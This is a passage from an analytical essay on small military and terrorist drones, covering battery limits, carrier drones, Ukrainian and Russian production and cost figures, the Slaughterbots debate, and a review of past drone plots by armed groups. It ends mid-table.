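A carrier drone brings small drones near their targets, so they need energy only for the last part of the trip. The Ukrainian Gogol-M can travel about 300 kilometres and release two FPV drones, which then fly another 10 to 20 kilometres, according to manufacturer's figures reported by Rozouvan in *Ukraine's Strategy Force Solution develops 'mother ship UAV' with 300 km range*. The FPV drones cover at most about 6 per cent of the total distance on their own batteries.

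Most of the gain comes from the carrier's ability to hold far more energy than a small drone could lift. The efficiency of its wing contributes less. With a *k* of 5, a winged aircraft uses about 0.55 watt-hours to move each kilogram one kilometre, compared with 2.5 for a multirotor like the Mavic 3, but the carrier also has to move itself. If the small drones make up a quarter of its loaded mass, it uses about 2.2 watt-hours per kilometre for each kilogram of drone it delivers, nearly as much as the drones would use if they could fly the distance themselves.

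Every two FPV drones need a larger aircraft to carry them. The Gogol-M can carry at most 9 kilograms, or 4.5 for each FPV drone, including its battery and warhead. If the carrier crashes on the way, both FPV drones are lost too. A carrier that returns can spread its cost over several trips, but it must keep enough energy for the flight back.

Russia uses the Molniya as a carrier. A Russian officer said a modernised version had carried an FPV drone up to 70 kilometres (Life.ru, *«Авиаматка» для FPV*, 2026). Another claimed a Molniya had flown a 120-kilometre route around Ukrainian jammers and destroyed a pickup truck (Lenta.ru, *Российская «Молния» пролетела 120 километров и уничтожила цель*, 2026). Both statements came through the state news agency RIA Novosti and are unconfirmed. The commander of a Ukrainian drone company gives a lower figure for Russian carriers, 45 to 50 kilometres from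 the front. His figure is probably closer to normal use, since he has no reason to understate the threat.

### Operation Spider's Web

In the longest-range attack of the war, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used trucks to bring small FPV drones close to Russian air bases and then attacked the bases with them. Ukraine says it used 117 drones and damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). CEPA, an American policy institute, reported that later assessments of one base, Olenya, found at least four bombers destroyed and four damaged.

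Forces News reports that the trucks were a few miles from the bases, one of which was 2,700 miles (about 4,300 kilometres) from Ukraine. If the drones flew 10 kilometres to that base, they covered about 0.2 per cent of the distance on battery power. Drones with the range available in 2023 would have been sufficient for the attack.

The operation took one year, six months and nine days to prepare, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Ukraine had to move equipment across a border and keep the plan secret throughout, and using trucks added new risks. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reported that the SBU planned to hit five bases but reached only four because the munitions meant for the fifth exploded on the way. Ground transport can make a drone's range almost irrelevant, but the number of attacks then depends on how often an intelligence service can repeat such an operation.

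### Waiting on the ground

A larger drone can also save energy by landing once it arrives, as the duct inspector does by perching. The Mavic 3 draws 98 watts while hovering. If we assume that its camera, radio and processor use 5 watts, a tenth of its usable battery energy would last about 4 minutes in a hover and almost an hour and a half on the ground.

Large FPV drones need much more power to fly than small ones, so they save more energy by landing to wait. The Ptashka-17 has a standby function and flies for at least 50 minutes. Its published battery capacity implies that it uses about 1 kilowatt on average in flight, or 2 kilowatts if the figure is for each of its two packs. Idle power does not appear to be public for this or similar drones, but even at 20 watts, an hour of waiting would use only about as much energy as a minute of flight.

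A drone waiting on the ground for vehicles to pass uses less energy to find a moving target than one searching from the air, which uses energy for every square kilometre it covers. This works only if somebody already knows where vehicles are likely to pass, and other drones may have spent many hours in the air to find out. Waiting does not extend a drone's range, because it still has to fly to the waiting place, take off again and have enough energy left for an attack. In winter the battery also cools while the drone stands idle, and may then deliver too little power for take-off.

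A company of Ukraine's Special Operations Forces specialises in this method. Its commander says in Kirtoka's *SOF strike UAV company commander Dzhokhar* (2026) that the company destroyed 105 vehicles in February 2026 and more than 100 in March, with fewer than ten crews. He calls the method 100 per cent effective. He also says the company uses an average of 500 drones a month, nearly five for every vehicle destroyed in February.

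Both statements can be true if "effective" means that the crews eventually destroy almost every vehicle they attack. The commander says crews use two drones per target, because they send more if the first does not set the vehicle on fire. At that rate, 105 vehicles would take 210 drones, which leaves 290 in an average month. The commander does not say in the interview what happened to those. Some may have gone to other targets or to training, and others may have failed, crashed or lost contact on the way.

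If all 500 drones flew against vehicles and each destroyed vehicle took two hits, 42 per cent of them hit something, close to the 43 per cent sortie success rate in Jajcay's team. The match is partly luck, since the calculation rests on two guesses and compares one month's results with drone use in an average month. But the commander's own numbers do not support a success rate near 100 per cent for each drone.

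## Supplying drones and batteries in large numbers

The 500 drones a month that one Ukrainian special forces company uses are a tiny share of the country's output. By Molloy's figures, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2025 more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones. (Molloy gives the rise as 900 per cent, but it is 900-fold.)

### What the production figures count

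Estimates of Ukraine's drone output in 2026 range from 6 million to 10 million, partly because they cover different types of drone. Zakharchenko (2026), in *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*, reported in July that Ukraine expected to make 6 to 7 million FPV drones during the year. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, later put FPV production at 8 to 9 million and said this excluded bombers, winged drones and interceptors (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). Zelenskyy's figure of 10 million a year, in Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026), appears to cover drones of every kind.

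The often-quoted figure of 20 million drones is a goal. *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help* (Korshak, 2026) attributes it to a deputy defence minister, who said Ukraine could build that many with enough investment.

*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that one state agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of almost 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the title, and it leaves out drones bought by brigades and volunteers.

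The best-known figure for Russian production is Ukrainian intelligence's estimate that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, about 3 million more than in 2025. *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a deputy defence minister on deliveries of drones in general, not just FPVs.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
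|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | Ukrainian FPV drones made in 2025 | Molloy |
| 6 to 7 million | Ukrainian FPV drones expected in 2026, as of July | Zakharchenko |
| 8 to 9 million | the same, as of November | Firsov, in РБК-Україна |
| 10 million | Ukrainian drones, apparently of all kinds, per year | Zelenskyy, in Struck-Feshchenko |
| 20 million | what Ukraine could make per year with more money | Korshak |
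| 7.3 million | Russian FPV drones planned for 2026 | Ukrainian intelligence, in РБК-Україна |

### Drones per target

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military, publish counts of their missions and results. According to h.ua's *СБС виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій за три місяці* (2026), they flew 435,700 strike missions from September to November 2026, hit 188,145 targets and killed or wounded 50,289 Russian soldiers. That is 2.3 strike missions per target hit and 8.7 per soldier killed or wounded.

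The first ratio is the same as for Jajcay's team, which hit with 43 per cent of its sorties, but the counts are not equivalent. Jajcay counted single-use drones, while the branch's missions probably include reusable bombers that can hit several targets in one flight. The targets also vary widely. 24 Канал's *Новий рекорд* (2026) lists 751 soldiers, 711 shelters and dugouts, and 176 vehicles among the 2,504 targets counted on one November day.

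A national estimate has to start from production. By 19 November, Ukraine's forces had recorded more than 2 million drone hits in 2026 and more than 320,000 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded by drones, according to defence ministry figures in h.ua's *Безпілотники України уразили понад 2 млн цілей у 2026 році* (2026). At Firsov's rate, factories would have made 7.1 to 8 million FPV drones by then.

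| Measure | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Unmanned Systems Forces: strike missions per target hit | 2.3 |
| Unmanned Systems Forces: strike missions per soldier killed or wounded | 8.7 |
| All forces: FPV drones made per recorded hit | 3.5 to 4 |
| All forces: FPV drones made per soldier killed or badly wounded | 22 to 25 |

The figures in the last two rows are rough because many of the drones were still in storage or went to training, and other types of drone made some of the hits. The definition of casualty in these rows is also stricter than in the second row.

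Units also differ widely. *Fighting for Survival*, a July 2026 blog post by Vernon, puts the gap between the worst and best units and drones at nearly tenfold. The Unmanned Systems Forces have 2.5 per cent of the military's personnel but hit 35 per cent of the targets, according to Радіо Свобода's *Сили безпілотних систем*. In October 2026 they hit 64,807 targets, according to 24 Канал's *Кожні 41 секунду* (2026), which was roughly a quarter of the national total of about 257,000. On either figure, their results are a poor guide to what an ordinary brigade achieves.

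Ukraine uses these differences to decide who gets drones. Units earn points for kills they can confirm on video and spend them in an online marketplace, ordering directly from manufacturers. This should reduce the number of drones used per target, because more of them go to crews who hit their targets, but it also gives every unit a reason to claim as many hits as possible. Specialists at Brave1, the state body behind the marketplace, check the recordings. *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the argument of the commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces that the true toll is higher because his pilots count only verified losses. Video can show that a drone reached a soldier, but it is much weaker evidence of how badly the soldier was wounded.

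Both armies seem to use far fewer drones than their factories make. Ukraine used an average of just over 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million for the year, roughly half of production. Katola (2026), in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*, also mentions a day in October when Russia used more than 10,000. Even 10,000 a day for a year would use only half of the planned 7.3 million. Growing stocks, incomplete counts and drones that never become fit to fly could explain part of the gap.

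### From the factory to the launch site

Jajcay describes countless Ukrainian assembly lines that build drones from cheap parts, some from dubious suppliers. A single unit may receive drones from many organisations, each with its own way of making them. Faults grounded a quarter of his team's drones, and the team usually found them while preparing for launch. Catching these faults at the factory would cost much less, because the army would not have paid to transport useless drones to the front.

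Vernon points out that units can choose among many drone models and work closely with makers, which helps them respond to new Russian tactics. But a crew that flies several models needs several kinds of spare parts. Molloy reports that the industry has begun to standardise and use interchangeable modules.

Stockpiled drones can also go out of date as radio frequencies change. In 2023 FPV drones mostly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, as crews moved away from the bands the enemy was jamming. A drone built for last year's band may need a new receiver or antenna before it is useful.

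As many as a dozen teams at the front may share a handful of frequencies. Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for one, and could be grounded for hours when Ukrainian units switched on their own jammers. A crew flying 15-minute sorties without a break could fly four an hour, but if it had to wait half an hour before each, it could fly only one every 45 minutes.

Weather can stop many drone crews at once. On 13 November 2026, when Russian troops attacked under fog, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces hit 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). This is only one day, but an assault normally exposes more soldiers to drones, so the fog may have reduced hits by more than the 36 per cent difference between the two days.

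| Step | Main loss or delay | What onboard guidance changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cells and parts | few suppliers, export rules | adds a camera and computer to buy |
| Assembly and testing | faulty drones | adds a part that can fail |
| Storage and transport | radio bands change | a weak link matters less at the end of the flight |
| Charging | chargers, handling, ageing packs | nothing |
| Waiting for a frequency | up to half an hour | little, because a pilot still flies most of the way |
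| Crew | weeks of training | shortens training |
| Weather | whole days lost | little, and image software needs a clear view |

A fully autonomous drone would not need a radio frequency, so it would not have to wait for one before launch. It would still need a working airframe, a charged battery and weather it can fly in.

### Charging 1,000 camera drones

Suppose a company owns 1,000 camera drones for light shows, each with a 75 watt-hour pack. A full charge for the whole fleet is

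1,000 × 75 Wh = 75 kWh

That is about as much as the battery of a large electric car holds. Chargers waste perhaps a tenth of the energy they draw, so the company would need about 83 kilowatt-hours from the grid, which would cost roughly $20.

Charging quickly is harder. A 65-watt charger takes about an hour and a half to fill one pack, since charging slows near the end. With 100 chargers, the company would need ten rounds, or 15 hours. With 1,000, it could finish in an hour and a half, but the chargers would together draw over 70 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary household connection supplies.

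Handling takes even longer if few people do it. If removing, connecting, checking and refitting a pack takes one minute, 1,000 packs take almost 17 hours of work. Setting each drone on its mark and switching it on might take another half a minute, so a crew of ten would need 50 minutes for all 1,000. If each drone draws 5 watts while it waits, the first ones switched on would lose about 6 per cent of their charge before the last one was ready.

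Packs also wear out. If each lasts 400 cycles and the fleet flies every night, the company must replace an average of 2.5 packs a day. It has to find the weak ones before they fail, because a formation can stay up only as long as its weakest battery unless some drones drop out early. And if each drone has a 99.9 per cent chance of working on the night, the chance that all 1,000 work is only

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37 per cent

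Launching the drones one per second would take nearly 17 minutes, more than a third of a Mavic 3's hovering time. Show operators instead lay their drones out in a grid and launch them in large groups, so preparation on the ground is critical. This method works at a very large scale. Guinness World Records credits an October 2025 show in Liuyang, China, with 15,947 drones in the air at once.

The failures operators have reported had little to do with stored energy. Intel recorded a flight of 1,218 drones for the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, but a smaller live flight planned for the ceremony did not go ahead, and the organisers blamed last-minute logistical changes. In December 2024, drones collided during a 500-drone show in Orlando, Florida, and one badly injured a child. In its preliminary report, the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed to errors in the show's alignment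 and in the settings sent to the drones before take-off.

These companies choose the date, control the site and recover nearly all their batteries, while an army that flies single-use drones needs a new battery pack for every flight.

### Cells, motors and export rules

If Ukraine's 8.5 million FPV drones carry an average of about 130 watt-hours each, they need 1.1 gigawatt-hours of cells, or about 60 million cylindrical cells of 18 watt-hours each. World demand for batteries passed 1,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, so the drones account for roughly a tenth of a per cent of it. Cells are plentiful overall, but it is difficult to get enough light, high-power ones from a supplier who will keep selling them.

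That supplier is usually Chinese. The agency reported in 2025 that China made more than three quarters of the batteries sold worldwide. In October 2024, Chinese sanctions cut off the battery supply of Skydio, an American drone maker. The company rationed customers to one battery per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring.

In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced that exporters would need licences for rechargeable lithium batteries with a specific energy of 300 watt-hours per kilogram or more. Ordinary FPV packs fall well below this threshold, but many of the silicon-anode and lithium-metal cells that suit long flights exceed it. The rules also covered graphite anode materials, which cell factories elsewhere buy from China. In November 2025 China suspended the rules for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

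The supply of drone motors is vulnerable in a similar way because they contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes most of them. Since April 2025, China has required export licences for several rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat.

Ukraine has moved furthest in replacing Chinese drones and parts. Molloy cites a Ukrainian substitute for the Mavic, nicknamed the Shmavik. In March 2025, Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it described as made entirely from Ukrainian components. Batteries are harder to replace because Ukrainian firms mostly assemble packs from imported cells. Cell factories need precise coating machines and very dry rooms, and missile attacks make them risky to build in Ukraine.

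Northvolt, the Swedish company that was Europe's largest attempt to build its own cell industry, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It made cells mainly for cars. Taiwan is an alternative source of high-power cells, but a fire in July 2025 stopped production at Molicel's large plant in Kaohsiung.

The United States has tried to create demand for domestic parts. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and critical components, including batteries and motors, for sale, though it later exempted some. American companies have good cells, such as Sion Power's Strike, but can't yet make many of them. Amprius has relied on contract manufacturers in Asia for much of its production. A ban can bring such companies customers, but new factories take years to build.

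### Cost against mortars and artillery

A sortie by Jajcay's team used about $500 worth of equipment. A mortar shell and a munition dropped from a reusable drone each cost less than $100. At a hit rate of 43 per cent, the team spent almost $1,200 per hit, enough to buy about 12 mortar shells.

The mortar is therefore cheaper whenever it needs fewer than a dozen shells. This is plausible for a stationary position that observers can see, but much less likely for a moving vehicle or two soldiers among trees. The drone also compares well with heavier guns, because a Western 155-millimetre artillery shell costs several thousand dollars.

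The usual reply to Jajcay is that reach and precision justify the drone's price, but recent data only weakly support the argument about reach. From September to November 2026, the Unmanned Systems Forces' hits averaged 3.55 kilometres deep, even including some strikes more than 2,500 kilometres away. A heavy mortar can fire about 7 kilometres. If the branch measures depth from the front line, a mortar some way behind it could not reach all of this zone, but most hits were probably still within range of a heavy mortar or a gun.

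Precision is the better argument for using drones instead of shells. According to Firsov, Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war to between two and four, and FPV drones can catch up with almost anyone. A shell that might wound several people in a large group may wound nobody in a group this small.

*Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports that a $400 drone destroyed a $19 million helicopter in July 2026. The helicopter cost as much as 47,500 of these drones, but spectacular hits are less useful as evidence because nobody knows how many drones crews lost in similar attempts.

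The Unmanned Systems Forces put their average cost per Russian soldier killed or wounded at $1,050 for the autumn, falling to $859 in November. At $500 per mission, 8.7 missions per casualty would cost over $4,300. The official figure makes sense if it includes only missions flown against soldiers, since 2.3 missions per target at $500 each cost about $1,160. It would then leave out what the branch spent attacking shelters, vehicles and other targets.

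How much a drone hit achieves also depends on what other weapons have done to the target first. Mandle (2025), in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles, and that most of their strikes on armour come after mines or missiles have stopped it. Molloy's estimate is much higher, with tactical drones accounting for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They could both be right, because Molloy includes damage and other kinds of drone, and her evidence runs to mid-2026.

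Drones account for over 95% of Ukraine's strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister (Thomas, 2026). This is good evidence that the army finds drones useful, but not that they are better value than shells, because Ukraine has at times been short of artillery ammunition. A country with plenty of shells faces a different choice. Jajcay warns that it would have to run separate supply chains for shells and drones, which would compete for the same resources.

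## Which attacks by small autonomous drones are realistic

Ukraine and Russia use millions of drones because each has factories, trained crews and a front line within a few kilometres of its launch sites. The best-known warning about small autonomous drones concerns attackers who may have none of these.

### The *Slaughterbots* exchange

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. It shows palm-sized drones that recognise faces, fly up to people and kill them with a small explosive charge. The drones are intended for armed forces, but unknown attackers soon use them against members of Congress and student activists. *Drone Swarms*, a study in the US government's collection, reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

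Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, closes the film with a call to ban such weapons. He said the film was meant to show that they can by their nature cause mass destruction, "because you can launch as many as you want".

Paul Scharre disagreed. He works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and earlier led the group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film "very much science fiction". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to:

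- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful, and said chicken wire would defeat the film's drones. He granted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that it was too late to stop them.

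Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also argued that Scharre's doubts about a ban did not fit the history of arms control, and that an unregulated arms race was unlikely to make anyone safer.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), Scharre replied that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how politics and institutions would respond. He predicted that non-state groups would carry out larger attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with drones that cooperate, and cited 13 homemade drones that had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He did not expect such groups to reach a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

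Events since then have supported parts of both positions. Governments now mass-produce small armed drones, as Russell feared. But these are FPV drones of several kilograms, built for the battlefield, and people still choose most of the targets. Non-state attacks have grown, as Scharre predicted, and none has come close to causing mass destruction.

None of Scharre's four assumptions concerns energy, although drones of the size shown in the film store very little. Russell's phrase about launching as many as you want also omits that every drone needs a charged battery and someone or something to bring it within a few kilometres of its destination.

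### Choussat's case for drone weapons of mass destruction

Choussat revived the argument in July 2026 and, unlike the film's makers, discussed energy directly. He argues that drones could become weapons of mass destruction without any new invention, because the airframes, sensors and tracking software already exist and only need to be integrated into a small, efficient machine.

Choussat argues that people still pilot most drones in Ukraine because a battlefield drone has to tell enemies from friends, see through camouflage and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, and only people do this well. An attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately needs much less from the software. He therefore concludes that the lack of fully autonomous weapons at the front is poor evidence that indiscriminate ones are far off.

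Choussat notes that drones have been able to map buildings and find people indoors since 2022. Those drones typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, and he expects a disposable version to cost thousands within a few years. Very small drones have navigated less well in tests. Niculescu and colleagues' 27-gram drone often failed when it met obstacles in unfamiliar places. Larger drones can carry better sensors and computers, but they cost more and are easier to see and hear.

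Choussat thinks weak or isolated states have more to gain from such weapons than the United States or China, which already have nuclear arms. Chemical weapons are hard to spread over a city, and biological ones can spread back to whoever releases them. Drones could threaten a city without spreading beyond it, so a state might want them as a deterrent. He adds that controls would be difficult because drones have so many civilian uses and their parts are ordinary consumer goods. Terrorists might then obtain them from a sponsor or by smuggling.

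He is also pessimistic about defence. He argues that jamming does not affect a drone that needs no radio link or satellite navigation, that interceptors can cost more than the drones they destroy, and that nets or directed-energy weapons cannot cover a whole city. His argument is more persuasive for cities than for single sites such as airports or stadiums, where a defender can concentrate several kinds of protection.

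### Four ways round the battery

Choussat calls energy "the main limiter" for small drones and offers four ways around it. These workarounds matter most for how long a threat could last.

Suppose a city wants 100 drones in the air at all times to monitor traffic, and each can fly for 15 minutes. The number of flights it needs is

flights = drones in the air × total time ÷ endurance

Keeping 100 small multirotors over a city for one day, at 15 minutes per flight, takes 100 × 1,440 ÷ 15 = 9,600 flights, each with a fresh charge. Russia, with its whole drone industry, used a similar number of attack drones on its heaviest days in 2026. Nobody without a comparable industry could keep this up for long, so any lasting threat depends on avoiding the need for so many flights.

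**Carriers**, such as the trucks used in Operation Spider's Web, save drones almost all the energy they would use to reach the target area. But the attacker must then get the carrier there undetected. It is larger and easier to find than the drones inside it, and if it is lost, all of them are lost too.

**Gliding** saves less than it seems to. In still air, an unpowered aircraft covers a distance of

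glide distance = height × lift-to-drag ratio

A small weather probe with a lift-to-drag ratio of 6, like the Black Widow's, would glide 3 kilometres from a height of 500 metres. A multirotor like the Mavic 3 would use about 9 per cent of its battery to fly the same distance. Gliding therefore saves little energy, and another aircraft has to lift the probe to 500 metres first. If the probe glides at 10 metres per second, a headwind of 5 metres per second halves the distance.

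Choussat cites FPV drones in Ukraine that use wings to reach more than 40 miles beyond the front line. Because those drones keep their motors running, they are good evidence that a wing makes powered flight more efficient, but they provide little evidence about gliding.

**Smaller payloads** substantially reduce the power a drone needs to hover. If a load makes up a third of a drone's take-off mass and shrinks by nine tenths, the drone becomes 30 per cent lighter. By the hover equation, it then needs 41 per cent less power, so a 15-minute flight becomes one of about 26 minutes. But a smaller weapon generally does less harm and has to get closer to do it, so an attack depends more on accuracy and the number of drones, and simple barriers become more effective. If the designer shrinks the whole drone along with its load, much of the gain disappears, because very small motors, propellers and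 batteries are inefficient and light aircraft struggle in wind.

**Waiting on the ground** saves the most energy per hour, because a landed drone can switch off its motors. Choussat thinks drones could wait for days or weeks. With its camera and computer running, the 30-gram duct inspector would use up a full battery in under three hours without flying. To wait for weeks, a drone would have to keep nearly everything off nearly all the time and still have enough charge to fly at the end. Cold, rain and damage would disable some drones, and people would have time to find and remove them. The attacker would also have no control over who comes past.

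| Way round the limit | What it saves | Where the burden goes |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | nearly all the travel energy | transport, secrecy, dependence on one vehicle |
| Gliding | a few kilometres of powered flight | another aircraft has to supply the height, wind matters more |
| Smaller payloads | up to two fifths of hover power in the example | accuracy, larger numbers, weakness against barriers |
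| Waiting on the ground | nearly all the power while landed | reliability, weather, discovery |

Choussat is therefore right that energy limits alone do not rule out his scenario. But his argument needs several of these savings at once, and their drawbacks add up. A wing that helps outdoors gets in the way in a corridor. Smaller payloads mean more drones, which need more carriers and more testing. An organisation with factories, test ranges and aircraft might manage all of this, so "few barriers" describes a state's position better than a terrorist group's.

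### What Choussat's readers objected

Readers who debated the article online mostly accepted the physics but questioned who would use such a weapon. Several pointed out that there are already simpler ways to kill many people, such as cars and rifles. Terrorists have had access to both for decades, and the public record shows roughly how often they use them and with what results. On this view, an attacker determined enough to build a drone fleet would usually choose something easier.

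This objection is strong for a person acting alone, who gains little from a difficult weapon. Another reader noted that it is weaker for a group with money but few members willing to die, because more funding buys more drones but not more suicide attackers. The objection hardly applies to a state that wants a deterrent. Choussat replied similarly that drones could threaten far more people than an ordinary weapon of the same size, and that their shock value might attract terrorists.

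Others doubted that a terrorist group could finish the engineering, because complicated weapons need repeated tests, which attract attention. Intelligence services have a good record against groups whose members have to coordinate, and a state that shelters such a group risks retaliation. He answered that terrorists would not have to develop anything once armies mass-produced autonomous drones, and pointed to the Houthis in Yemen, who already use Iranian-designed long-range drones.

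The Houthi example supports his point about access to hardware, but those weapons came with training and technical help from a government. A reader added that the components, unlike the software, are already standard goods. That may change, since software is far easier to copy than a factory.

One reader expected better technology to help defenders as well as attackers, and others asked about interceptor drones. Choussat replied that defenders need interceptors everywhere, while an attacker can concentrate on one place. Both views could be right, since interceptors may well be able to protect a stadium for an afternoon but be too few to protect a city.

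Drones may be better suited to killing a prominent individual than to mass attack. An assassination needs only one successful flight and is closer to what attackers have attempted.

### The record of armed groups

*On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) traces how violent groups have used drones since the 1990s. It describes long periods of stability broken by short bursts of innovation. It was published in the *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, West Point.

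The first stable period lasted until 2014, and most attacks during it failed. The Lebanese group Hezbollah launched at least three drones at Israel in the 2006 war, and Hamas launched at least two in 2014. Israel shot them all down, though both groups had help from Iran. Hezbollah's greatest success with drones in those years came in 1997, when it used intercepted video from Israeli drones to ambush a commando unit, killing 12 soldiers.

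Between 2014 and 2018, Islamic State armed ordinary commercial drones in large numbers. It had no state sponsor, but it controlled territory in Syria and Iraq where it could experiment, often with little opposition. It also organised weapons production centrally and bought parts through a network of front companies. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022), in *Swarming Terror*, quote an American general who described 12 Islamic State drones overhead at one point during the battle of Mosul in 2016.

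Many groups then copied Islamic State without going much beyond it. Hamas used drones on a larger scale in its attack of 7 October 2023, disabling cameras, observation towers and communications along the Gaza border with small commercial drones before its fighters crossed. It also used 35 Zouari drones, its own fixed-wing model. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, puts the number of modified commercial drones in the attack at more than 100.

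The Syrian armed group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) had its own drone brigade and workshops by the time it helped overthrow the government in December 2024. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite reports that Ukrainian intelligence had supplied HTS with about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators.

| Group and date | Number of drones | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah, 2006 | at least 3 | all shot down |
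| Hamas, 2014 | at least 2 | both shot down |
| Islamic State, 2016 | 12 overhead at once | part of the battle for Mosul |
| Attackers in Syria, 2018 | 13 | attack on a Russian air base, result not given |
| Hamas, 2023 | over 100 commercial, plus 35 Zouari | disabled border surveillance and helped fighters cross |
| HTS, 2024 | about 150 FPV drones supplied | part of a successful offensive |

The numbers have clearly grown, though the rows count different things and the last is a delivery, not an attack. The numbers are also small compared with those of a state at war. At its average rate in 2025, Ukraine used 150 FPV drones about every 33 minutes. The two most successful cases, in 2023 and 2024, were ground offensives in which drones helped thousands of fighters, so they are weak evidence of what the drones could have done alone.

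The Houthis are the main exception on distance. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite a US intelligence estimate that the group's Iranian-supplied drones have ranges of 900 to 2,500 kilometres. These are much larger aircraft with engines, so their range isn't limited by batteries. Paterson and Khalil report that the Houthis have also tried to develop hydrogen-powered drones, which suggests that limited endurance concerns them.

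In March 2025, Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage forecast that the war in Ukraine would set off another burst, as groups copied its FPV drones, the numbers it uses them in and eventually its software. At that time they had found no true swarms even in Ukraine, where people coordinated the drones with help from software.

### Plots away from the battlefield

Someone planning an attack in a country at peace has no territory to test drones in and usually no sponsor. Paterson and Khalil find that violent plots involving drones have increased sharply over the past five years, but that the attempts "have so far fallen short".

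| Date | Place | Drones | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | United States, government buildings | 3 planned | arrest |
| 2018 | Venezuela, the president | 2 | attack failed |
| 2020 | Pennsylvania, a power station | number not given | not given |
| 2021 | Iraq, the prime minister | number not given | assassination failed |
| 2023 | United Kingdom, drones for Islamic State | number not given | arrest |
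| 2024 | Arizona, a parade | 1 planned | arrest |
| 2024 | Tennessee, a power station | 1 planned | arrest |
| October 2025 | Belgium, politicians | 1 planned | plot foiled |
| November 2025 | Queensland, target not given | 1 | seven arrests |

That makes three cases in the ten years to 2020 and six in the five years after. The increase is probably real, since drones have become cheaper and better known, but nine cases are too few to measure a trend. Police who look harder for drones will also find more, and the list leaves out plots that nobody discovered. Attackers have also used drones to scout targets, as the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 did.

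Every case for which the brief gives a number involved three drones or fewer. Most of the plots ended in arrest, so the drones' endurance was never tested. The two attacks that went ahead were attempts to kill a head of state or government, which fits the suggestion that drones appeal most to people with a single target.

Paterson and Khalil stress that the weapon will not necessarily keep failing. A plot that the police stop is evidence of how well the plotters kept their secret, but it reveals little about whether the drone would have worked.

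### Why many drones at once are difficult

Kallenborn and colleagues write that buying 50 drones is easy, but most terrorist cells have too few people to fly them. They cite an estimate by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that a pilot who controls more than about four drones at once is much less likely to complete the mission. At four drones per pilot, 50 drones need 13 pilots, who have to be trained and coordinated without anyone noticing.

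The alternative is software that lets the drones avoid obstacles and each other. Kallenborn and colleagues point out that this requires combining data from several sensors and running complex coordination programs. They also doubt that terrorists would want such drones, since affordable ones carry a few pounds at most and other means of attack carry far more. Their longer study, *A Plague of Locusts* (2022), therefore assesses terrorists' motivation as well as their capability.

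The estimate of four drones per pilot is from 2008 and is out of date. Light shows now fly thousands of drones at once without anyone steering them individually. But these drones use satellite navigation to follow preplanned paths over a site that the company controls and that has no obstacles. It is still hard to make many drones respond sensibly to unfamiliar surroundings. Better AI is likely to make this easier, so of all the limits on terrorists, this one will probably disappear soonest.

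Kallenborn takes the long-term danger seriously. HSToday's *Should Killer Drone Swarms Be Considered Weapons of Mass Destruction?* reports his view that armed, fully autonomous swarms belong in the same legal category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This fits with his doubts about terrorists, since a state could build a swarm that a small cell could not.

### An individual, a group and a state

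How far small drones can reach, how many can fly at once and for how long depend mostly on who is behind them.

| | Individual | Organised group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
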